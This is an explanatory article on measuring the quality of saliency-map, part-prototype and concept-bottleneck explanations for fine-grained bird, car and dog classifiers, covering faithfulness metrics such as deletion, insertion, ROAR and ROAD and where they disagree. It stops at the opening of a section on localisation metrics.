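# Measuring the quality of explanations from fine-grained image classifiers

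## Fine-grained classifiers and what their explanations claim

Fine-grained image classification means telling apart categories that look alike, such as two species of sparrow, two breeds of hound or two model years of the same car. A neural network trained to do this takes a photograph and returns a category, usually with a probability. That output alone gives a birdwatcher who doubts the answer nothing to check. Researchers have therefore developed explanations to go with it, most often a highlighted region of the photograph, and metrics for judging how good those explanations are.

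*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. An explanation can therefore fail by misdescribing the model, or by describing it correctly in terms that people can't understand.

### Three datasets and their annotations

CUB-200-2011 is the main dataset for work on self-explaining image classifiers. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, with about 60 for most species (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Some species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. A single species can also look very different across photographs, because the bird may be flying, swimming or half hidden behind a branch.

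The dataset is useful for testing explanations because it is heavily annotated. Every image has a bounding box around the bird. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also marked the position of 15 body parts, such as the back, breast, eye and leg, and recorded whether each part was visible. Five workers did this for every image, and the dataset keeps the median of their clicks. Several later metrics depend on these points, called keypoints. A keypoint marks where the beak is but not how far it extends. The workers also filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour alone has 15 options). Wah and colleagues warn that the part locations and attributes are more subjective and more prone to annotation error than the species labels.

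Stanford Cars and Stanford Dogs come with much less annotation. For the cars, Krause, Deng and colleagues, in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, collected 16,185 images and had workers draw one bounding box per image. They counted 197 classes, but TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 196 for the released version, typically defined by make, model and year. Stanford Dogs has 20,580 images of 120 breeds, and each image has a breed label and a bounding box. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, give the basset hound and the bloodhound as a hard pair because they have similar faces and differ mainly in colour. Many of the dog photographs also contain people and man-made surroundings, so the backgrounds vary more than in other animal datasets.

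The car and dog datasets have no part annotations, so checking whether a highlighted region falls on a headlight or a muzzle would require annotating the images first. For this reason, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) built their benchmark in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* mainly on CUB. In practice, metrics that need part annotations are mostly limited to birds.

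### Explaining a black box with a saliency map

A standard classifier has two stages. A backbone, a network pretrained on a large general collection of images, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors. A final layer turns the grid into one score per class. The numbers in the vectors have no named meanings, so a person learns very little from reading them. Such a classifier is a black box in the sense that its structure does not explain its predictions.

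Post-hoc methods leave the classifier unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards. They usually produce a saliency map, a heatmap that assigns each pixel or patch a share in the prediction. Gradient methods calculate how much a class's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Perturbation methods cover or blur parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, applies gradients to the feature grid and stretches the coarse result to the size of the photograph. In each case, the user sees the original picture with warm colours over the parts that supposedly influenced the prediction.

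These methods are attractive because they need no change to the classifier. However, a separate procedure with its own assumptions produces the map, and that procedure can fail without any change in the classifier. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) objected that post-hoc visualisations do not explain how a network reaches its decisions. Their alternative, ProtoPNet, was the first part-prototype network, a type of classifier that scores classes from the similarity between image patches and learned prototypes.

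### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Like other classifiers, ProtoPNet starts with a backbone. For birds, Chen and colleagues resize the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and the backbone turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 locations. Each location holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the configuration, and lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the resized photograph.

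The model also stores prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same length. There are ten per species and so 2,000 for the whole of CUB. It compares every prototype *p* with the feature vector *z* at every location of the grid, using the score

$$\mathrm{sim}(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\lVert z-p\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. When the vectors coincide, the score reaches its maximum, $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and it sinks towards zero as they move apart. With a negligible $\epsilon$ and natural logarithms, a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the score rewards very close matches.

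For each prototype this yields 49 similarities arranged in a grid, the activation map. The model keeps only the largest:

$$g_p=\max_{z}\ \mathrm{sim}(z,p)$$

Taking the maximum over locations lets a prototype of a head respond wherever the head appears in the picture. It also means that a single location determines the prototype's contribution, whether that location shows a head or a twig.

The last step is a weighted sum. The score of class *k* is

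$$\mathrm{score}_k=\sum_p w_{k,p}\,g_p$$

and a standard normalisation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The weights begin at 1 between a class and its own prototypes and at −0.5 between a class and everyone else's. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it lacks the marks of that one".

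Their worked example is a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species matches best at the bird's head, with a similarity of 6.499, and another at the wing, with 4.392. At weights of 1, these two would add 10.891 to the species' score. The model computes the same kind of sum for the other 199 species, and the red-bellied woodpecker scores highest.

To show this to a user, the software enlarges the activation map to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heatmap. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the map's 95th percentile. Next to the box, it displays the prototype as a patch of a training photograph. It can do this because a training step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same species. The software crops the patch from that image using the same percentile rule. Implementations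 differ in details such as the threshold. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) uses the 90th percentile, which gives a larger box for the same activation map.

The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on training, so it has to be measured.

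### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models also build the explanation into the classifier, but they use words instead of ProtoPNet's image patches. The network first predicts named attributes, such as "red crown" or "barred wing", and then computes the species from those predictions alone. CUB suits this design because its 312 attributes supply training targets for the first stage. The user sees a score for each attribute and can tell which attributes raised the woodpecker score. Someone has to annotate the attributes beforehand, whereas ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from species labels without part annotations.

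### What can be false in each explanation

A saliency map implies only that the score for a class depended more on the highlighted pixels than on the rest. If the map highlights a woodpecker's crown but painting over the crown doesn't change the score, there is good reason to doubt that implication. A user cannot tell from the map whether the classifier relied on the crown's colour or its outline, or whether the map for a different species would highlight the same pixels.

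ProtoPNet's display supports a fuller explanation: this head looks like that head, and therefore the bird is a red-bellied woodpecker. The "therefore" is accurate because the model's final layer computes the class score as a weighted sum of the similarity scores. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, therefore treat the reasoning process as correct by design and question only the visualisation of the prototypes. The rest of the explanation can still mislead. "Looks like" means that the feature vectors of two patches are close, but such patches may not resemble each other to a person. "This" refers to the region inside the box, but, as Sacha and colleagues stress, the feature vector for that region often depends on pixels outside it. The user supplies the word "head", and training does not check that a prototype marks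 the same body part in every photograph, so one that marks the head in this picture may mark the belly in the next.

The weak point of a concept bottleneck model is that its units may not detect the attributes they are named after. The unit labelled "red crown" learned to match the annotators' answers, and it may do so from the crown, from another feature that red-crowned birds tend to share, or from the tree behind them. A reader can therefore follow how the model gets from attributes to species and still be misled about what those attributes represent.

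### Five properties on one woodpecker

Suppose that a classifier names the bird in a photograph a red-bellied woodpecker and that the explanation highlights its head.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the highlight reflects what the model computes. A highlight on the woodpecker's head is faithful if the head raised the woodpecker's score, and unfaithful if the score came from the bark of the tree. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person. An ornithologist would accept the head as a reason but reject the bark. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. If a model has learned to recognise woodpeckers by their tree trunks, a faithful map would highlight the trunk and look implausible, while a map of the head would be plausible but unfaithful.

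Localisation accuracy measures how well the highlighted region fits an annotation, such as whether it lies inside the bird's bounding box or contains the keypoint of the part it is supposed to show. Consistency, in the literature on prototypes, is measured across photographs. A prototype is consistent if it marks the head in nearly all pictures of red-bellied woodpeckers, and the consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass. Stability tests add noise to the first photograph, too little to change what a person sees in it, and the stability score records how often the prototype still marks the head.

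### The Co-12 properties

These five are a selection. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three of those papers evaluated the method only with individual examples, and one in five ran a user study. They also drew up twelve properties of a good explanation, called Co-12, from the conceptual literature. They argue that researchers should measure these properties separately instead of declaring a model interpretable or not.

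| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How truthfully the explanation describes the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs receive identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs receive similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well the explanation separates this outcome from others |
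| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard the features in the explanation are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | The size of the explanation |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes probability information, and how accurate that is |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs |
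| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or influence it |

The scheme is still used and has spread beyond images. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, takes most of its evaluation methods from the scheme.

Co-12 calls faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", and it covers stability under "continuity". "Consistency" has two meanings. In Co-12 it is close to determinism. The same photograph, run twice, should produce the same explanation, and models trained from different random starting points should give the same explanation if they reason the same way. A prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the belly in another does not violate this. Nauta and Seifert, who applied the twelve properties to part-prototype models, discuss that problem under covariate complexity, since a feature that stands for several things is hard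 to understand. From here on, "consistency" means that a prototype matches the same part across photographs, unless Co-12 is named.

Localisation accuracy fits best under coherence, where Nauta and Seifert place agreement with annotated data. Annotations record what people consider the parts of a bird, so a high localisation score is evidence that the explanation matches human ideas, but it may have little to do with faithfulness. The consistency score also tends to reward agreement with human ideas, because it too depends on keypoints. A metric based on body parts would give a lower score to a prototype that responds reliably to a colour or texture no annotator labelled.

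### Why every metric is a proxy

Scoring a classifier is straightforward because each test photograph is labeled with the species, but no photograph is labeled with the right explanation. That explanation would be a true account of what one particular network computed, so it depends on the network. For example, two classifiers may both name the woodpecker correctly, one from its crown and the other from the tree's bark. Anyone with the weights can inspect the whole computation, but it consists of an enormous number of multiplications, and it is hard to establish which short, readable account of them is true. CUB's keypoints cannot supply that account because they record where the head is, whether or not the network used it.

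Visual inspection cannot show whether an explanation is accurate, a point Nauta and colleagues take from Gilpin and colleagues. If the heatmap falls on the tree trunk, it is accurate if the classifier relies on the trunk and wrong if the classifier relies on the bird, and a viewer cannot tell which is the case by looking. Nauta and colleagues also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. A viewer who sees a crisp outline of a woodpecker may therefore mistake it for insight into the model.

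Artificial images provide the closest thing to a known correct answer against which to check an explanation. A researcher can generate pictures in which only certain shapes determine the class, train a model until its accuracy is almost perfect, and check whether the explanation picks out those shapes. Nauta and Seifert recommend such tests, provided that the high accuracy makes it reasonable to assume the model uses the intended shapes. Photographs of birds rarely permit that assumption, because crown, wing, posture and habitat all vary together with the species.

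So each metric measures a proxy for the missing answer. Deletion tests measure how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted region is removed, on the assumption that its response to an altered photograph is informative about its response to the intact one. Localisation metrics use annotators' boxes and clicks, on the assumption that a network ought to use the parts that people name. Consistency and stability scores count how often a prototype matches the same keypoints. Frequent matches suggest that the prototype has a fixed meaning but don't establish what that meaning is.

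Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies favour simple explanations that resemble what participants expected, at the expense of methods that follow the network more closely. By contrast, Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed a widely used classification of evaluation methods, consider computed metrics best suited to kinds of model that user studies have already found interpretable, though they value these metrics for their low cost and for cases where experiments with people would be unethical or premature.

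## Faithfulness: removing parts of the image and watching the prediction

Most measures of faithfulness alter the region that an explanation highlights, run the classifier again and record how the prediction changes. Nobody has to annotate the photographs, and the result does not depend on what a person would accept as a good reason.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave that independence as a main reason for their two scores, deletion and insertion.

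### The deletion and insertion scores

The deletion score needs a photograph, a classifier and a saliency map:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record its probability for the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
3. Set the next *N* pixels in the ranking to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until no pixels remain.
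5. Plot the probability against the fraction of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose that the classifier gives "red-bellied woodpecker" a probability of 0.9 on the intact photograph, and that this falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the image disappears. The area consists of four strips. Each is a quarter wide and as high as the average of the probabilities at its two edges:

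$$0.25\times(0.70+0.35+0.15+0.05)=0.3125$$

Another map of the same photograph might rank the pixels less well and produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The area under its curve is 0.5375. A lower area is better, so the first map counts as more faithful.

The first strip supplies 0.175 of the 0.3125, more than half. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) says that, in general, the first steps largely determine both scores. The score also depends on where the calculation stops. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies use every pixel, but some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. If the woodpecker calculation stopped halfway and averaged over that half, the same map would score 0.525 instead of 0.3125. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore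 comparable only if the settings match.

Insertion measures whether the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the prediction, whereas deletion measures whether the prediction needs them. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, most important first. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area under the curve is 0.7, and higher is better.

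Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores together with an explanation method, also called RISE. It covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. On ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, with the network ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. The deletion score and the RISE method both rely on darkening pixels and measuring the same probability, so the test is likely to suit RISE better than a gradient-based method.

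*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add secondary evidence early. Both that paper and *Look at the Variance!* prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion begins far from it.

### Testing the size of the attributions

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that gives the crown 0.51 and the trunk 0.49 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Two other measures test the attribution values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents both in a common notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the predicted class on image $x$, and let $\phi_i$ be the attribution the map gives to patch $i$.

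Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, draws many random sets $S$ of a fixed number of patches. For each set it replaces the patches with a neutral value, measures the fall in the score, and compares that fall with the sum of the patches' attributions:

$$\mathrm{FC}=\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image after the replacement, and a value near 1 means that sets with large attributions also cause large falls.

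Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), requires the attributions to predict the size of the fall. It draws random perturbations $I$, subtracts each from the image, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. If each patch counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed, $\phi^{\top}I$ is the sum of the removed patches' attributions.

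Suppose a heatmap gives three patches, the crown, the wing and the trunk, attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them one at a time lowers the score by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.98 and the infidelity is about 0.007. If the heatmap doubles every attribution, the correlation stays at 0.98, but the infidelity rises to about 0.18. Deletion tests the order of the attributions, correlation tests their proportions, and infidelity tests their amounts, so a heatmap rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for display can have high infidelity even when its proportions are right.

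### The mask can cause the drop

All four measures feed the classifier images unlike any in its training data. For example, a photograph of a woodpecker with its crown blacked out is out-of-distribution, so the network's response may have little to do with the missing crown.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, which reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images still held most of the information needed to classify them, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

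This matters for ranking explanations because it doesn't affect every map equally. Different maps produce masks of different shapes. One may scatter thousands of dark specks over the bird while another cuts out a single compact hole, and a network may handle one much better than the other. A difference between two deletion scores can therefore reflect the masks' shapes as much as the maps' accuracy.

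### Blurring and inpainting

The simplest remedy is a less abrupt replacement, such as blurring. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image because pixels added to a blank canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval region on a plain background may be classified as a balloon. Blurring removes most of the detail without adding sharp edges.

They did not use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse colour that survives the blur. A bird's red crown, for example, is still visible as a red smudge on top of its head. The photograph looks more natural, but the evidence remains, so an accurate map scores worse than it should.

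Inpainting uses a second, generative network to fill the hole with something plausible. The result can look like an ordinary photograph, which addresses the out-of-distribution objection more directly, but the score depends on what the second network paints. If it restores the red crown, the classifier's confidence won't fall. If it paints another species' crown instead, the confidence falls partly because of the new crown and partly because the red one is missing.

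### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues instead trained networks on masked images, so that the masks in the test images would not be new to them. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the masked training images. If accuracy falls sharply on the masked test images, the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

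The test covered 18 variants of explanation methods on three datasets, including Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. The basic methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. These included plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did far better. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, did worse than a single map.

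Retraining takes a lot of computation. The experiment trained five networks for each method and removal level, which required 450 training runs per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, because 120 training runs on ImageNet would have been too many.

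ROAR also has a conceptual problem, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the network that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it describes a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed pixels.

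Their own artificial example gives some reason to doubt this. Four of its sixteen features carry the signal, and all sixteen share a noise component. Hooker and colleagues rank the twelve signal-free features as most important, which is the worst possible ranking, and remove features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, so the bad ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds until all twelve are gone, and they conclude that retraining exposes the bad ranking. Yet a linear model fitted to all sixteen features can use the twelve to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. Such a model does depend on the twelve, and the retrained model cancels the noise in another way. The example shows that ROAR correctly identifies where the signal lies in the data, which is different from identifying what the first model computed.

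Redundant features cause a similar difficulty. If a species has both a distinctive crown and a distinctive back, a retrained network can switch to the back when the crown is removed. Accuracy may stay high until both are removed, even if the original network relied on the crown alone. Hooker and colleagues test several removal levels partly because a sudden late drop in accuracy can reveal such cases.

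### ROAD and the advantage of blurry maps

Retraining can also introduce error, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. If the removed pixels trace a long bill, their outline helps the network identify the bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROAD (remove and debias) to address this. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline harder to detect. It also skips retraining, so it needs much less computation than ROAR. However, it partly brings back the problem with blurring, since neighbouring pixels often have the colour of the pixel they replace.

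ROAD, like ROAR, is also biased towards blurrier maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) noted that Grad-CAM did slightly better than a sharper method on ROAR, and that smoothing the sharper maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised 2026) then studied the effect systematically by blurring maps from several methods, or spreading each map's high values over neighbouring pixels, without using the model or the photograph. In 81 comparisons over three datasets, blurring improved the average ROAR result 76 times and the ROAD result 78 times. The effect was particularly strong on CUB.

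The clearest evidence comes from masks that use no explanation at all. Song and colleagues removed either random scattered pixels or one random rectangle from the bird photographs, retrained, and measured accuracy:

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

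In ROAR, lower accuracy indicates a better explanation, so a randomly placed rectangle scores far better than random pixels, although neither contains any information about the model.

Song and colleagues support this with a proof that processing a map without reference to the model cannot add information about the model. In their smallest example, an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. The original map shows which pixel is important to the model's prediction. A processing step then overwrites the map so that it always ranks the first pixel highest. The ROAR result improves because the pixel that determines the label is now always removed, but the map no longer contains any information about the model.

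The proof is less relevant to ordinary blurring than it may seem, because the amount of information in a map is not the same as its accuracy. Reversing a map, so that the most important pixel becomes the least important, preserves all its information but ruins it as an explanation. Blurring a speckled gradient map could discard information and still bring the highlight closer to what the network uses. The rectangle is harder to dismiss. A difference in ROAR or ROAD scores between a smooth map and a speckled one means little without a random baseline for each, with masks of the same shape.

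### Scrambling the weights

Another test changes the model instead of the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map each time. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned about woodpeckers, so a map that hardly changes could not have been showing that knowledge. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network, stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. A related check compares maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with those from a normally trained one.

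Later work disputed how much a failure proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of task confounds the result. If one object stands out against an empty background, a trained network and a scrambled one may both respond to it, and two accurate maps would then look alike. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Features that were strongly active before scrambling tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so an accurate map should change only to a certain extent. They also showed that uninformative noise can easily pass the check.

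Both objections are sound, so the check can only screen out bad methods. A map that doesn't depend on any of the network's weights can't explain the network, so a method that produces such maps still fails. But the check can't rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change, because nobody knows how much an accurate map should change. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies especially to bird photographs because most of them show one bird against foliage or sky.

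### How far the criteria disagree

If these measures all tracked one property, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) tested four methods on two networks, and deletion and insertion ranked the methods in the same order on both. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen methods on ten metrics, and its rankings appear to agree much less.

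The table below shows how six of the methods rank among all fifteen, based on their scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Occlusion slides a blank square over the image. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to randomly masked copies, and LRP passes the class score backwards through the layers. DeepFaith, Guo and colleagues' method, is a network trained to produce maps that score well on metrics like these. Four of the metrics remove the most important regions first. Insertion restores them first, and negative perturbation removes the least important regions first and gives a better score if the prediction holds.

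| Method | Deletion | Positive perturbation | Region perturbation | Iterative removal | Insertion | Negative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| LRP | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepFaith | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| LIME | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first of the fifteen methods for faithfulness by deletion but eleventh by insertion. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.59, so a method that does well on one tends to do badly on the other.

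The six metrics fall into two groups that rank the methods differently. The four that start by removing the most important regions have the same top six methods and the same bottom five. The other two, insertion and negative perturbation, agree with each other on the top six. Some of this agreement follows from how the metrics are defined. Restoring the most important quarter of an image to a blank canvas produces the same picture as deleting the least important three quarters, provided the fill is the same, so the six metrics amount to versions of two tests. Guo and colleagues summarise each method by its average rank over the ten metrics, and that average depends on how many versions of each test they include.

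The correlation-based metrics have a different problem. The highest faithfulness correlation in the comparison is only 0.057, for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Infidelity, as Guo and colleagues define it, is also a correlation but uses differently drawn sets of patches, and Grad-CAM++ ranks thirteenth on it with −0.017. With values this close to zero, the ranking may be largely noise.

Guo and colleagues prove that a single map can be optimal on all ten metrics at once. The proof assumes that some map's summed attributions correlate best with the score changes for every possible collection of patches. That assumption fails when patches interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example of an image with four patches and a class score of 20. Removing patch 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively, so patches 1 and 2 should have the largest attributions. But removing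 patches 1 and 2 together lowers the score by only 14, while removing patches 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19. No fixed set of attributions can therefore rank both the single patches and the pairs correctly.

Shanklin and colleagues compare three maps of this image using infidelity and two other measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after removing a map's top two patches (higher is better). Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those two patches (lower is better).

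| Attributions | Top two patches | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three maps is the best by one criterion. The example has no noise or implausible behaviour, since adding a patch never lowers the score.

### Whether faithfulness leaves the choice open

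Shanklin and colleagues generalize from such cases by rewriting eight criteria, including insertion, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The eight criteria fall into three groups. Some require attributions to predict or track the change in score, others require the score to change when the highlighted features do, and the rest require either that those features maintain the score on their own or that the remaining features make little difference.

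Shanklin and colleagues then consider three reasons why criteria might disagree. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea that is too incomplete to settle every case, or agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect instruments. They argue for the second reason, because an explanation needs a definite claim to be accurate and a heatmap doesn't express one. A highlighted crown could mean that the prediction depends on the crown, or that the crown alone would support it. Evaluators can choose between these readings only by considering the explanation's purpose, so they should justify a criterion by its use instead of searching for the correct one.

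Guo and colleagues' rankings fit this account well, because methods change places mainly between tests of dependence and tests of sufficiency, and much less among tests of the same claim. The account also helps people choose a test. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on tree trunks should remove the trunk, since a good insertion score would not show that the classifier depends on it. A birdwatcher who wants to know whether the crown is enough to identify the species needs an insertion test instead.

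The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues consider only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This excludes ROAR, and it would also exclude weight randomisation and any test that inspects the internal computation. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns that computation has a rival idea of the concept, but they excluded that person's criteria from the start. They argue against the third explanation on the grounds that their formulas reproduce each criterion exactly, so the criteria must define different quantities. But two poor proxies for one property would also define different quantities, so exact reproduction doesn't show whether the inventors meant to measure the same thing.

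For photographs, imperfect measurement probably explains much of the variation in results. Neither the developer nor the birdwatcher wants to know how the classifier reacts to blacked-out patches, so their purposes give no reason to prefer a black fill to a blurred one, yet the choice can change the result. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement may be a matter of purpose or of measurement, depending on the setting. In their case study, the notice that a US bank must send to a rejected loan applicant, the applicant's figures can sensibly be replaced with those of someone who only just qualified. The equivalent for a sparrow would be the same photograph with one marking changed to that of the most similar species, which is much harder to produce.

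### Small marks on similar birds

Most of this evidence comes from general photographs, in which a dog differs from a car over thousands of pixels. Two sparrows may differ in a pale ring around the eye that covers perhaps 25 pixels of a resized photograph. Guo and colleagues' deletion test on ImageNet removes a sixteenth of the image (3,136 pixels) at each step. At that setting, the first step would remove the eye ring along with most of the head, so a map of the ring would score the same as a map of the whole face.

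Using smaller steps helps only a little. Suppose that the classifier's confidence of 0.9 depends only on the ring and drops to zero once the ring is removed. A map that ranks the ring first gets a deletion score below 0.001. A map that spreads over a head of 1,000 pixels and ranks the ring last among them gets about 0.018. Both scores look nearly perfect on a scale that runs to 0.9. Stopping at 3.6 per cent of the pixels and averaging over that part would give clearly different scores, about 0.01 and 0.5. However, when the mask is very small, the classifier may reconstruct the hidden region from its surroundings, a problem that Petsiuk and colleagues described.

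The fill colour is a particular risk with birds. Black caps distinguish chickadees and many terns from other birds, so a mask that blackens a crown may add a field mark as well as remove one. The confidence then falls because the image now resembles another species, and separating this effect from that of losing the original feature would require retraining or a less conspicuous fill. Removing whole body parts from computer-generated birds avoids some of these difficulties but is a coarser test.

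The choice between probabilities and raw class scores also matters more for fine-grained classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives one sparrow species a raw score of 14, its closest lookalike 13 and the other 198 species scores near zero. The softmax gives the first species a probability of 0.73. If removing the wing, which both species share, lowers both scores by 3, the probability remains 0.73. A deletion curve based on probability would show no effect from removing the wing, whereas one based on the raw score would show a substantial drop. The probability curve measures the evidence that separates the species from its lookalike, while the raw-score curve measures all the evidence for the species, including features the two share.

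## Localisation: whether the explanation points at the right place

A localisation metric compares a saliency map with an annotation showing where an object or one of its parts is in the photograph. It doesn't alter the photograph or run the classifier again, so it takes little compute. However, someone has to annotate the photograph, and the score depends on what they choose to mark.

### Scoring a map against a box

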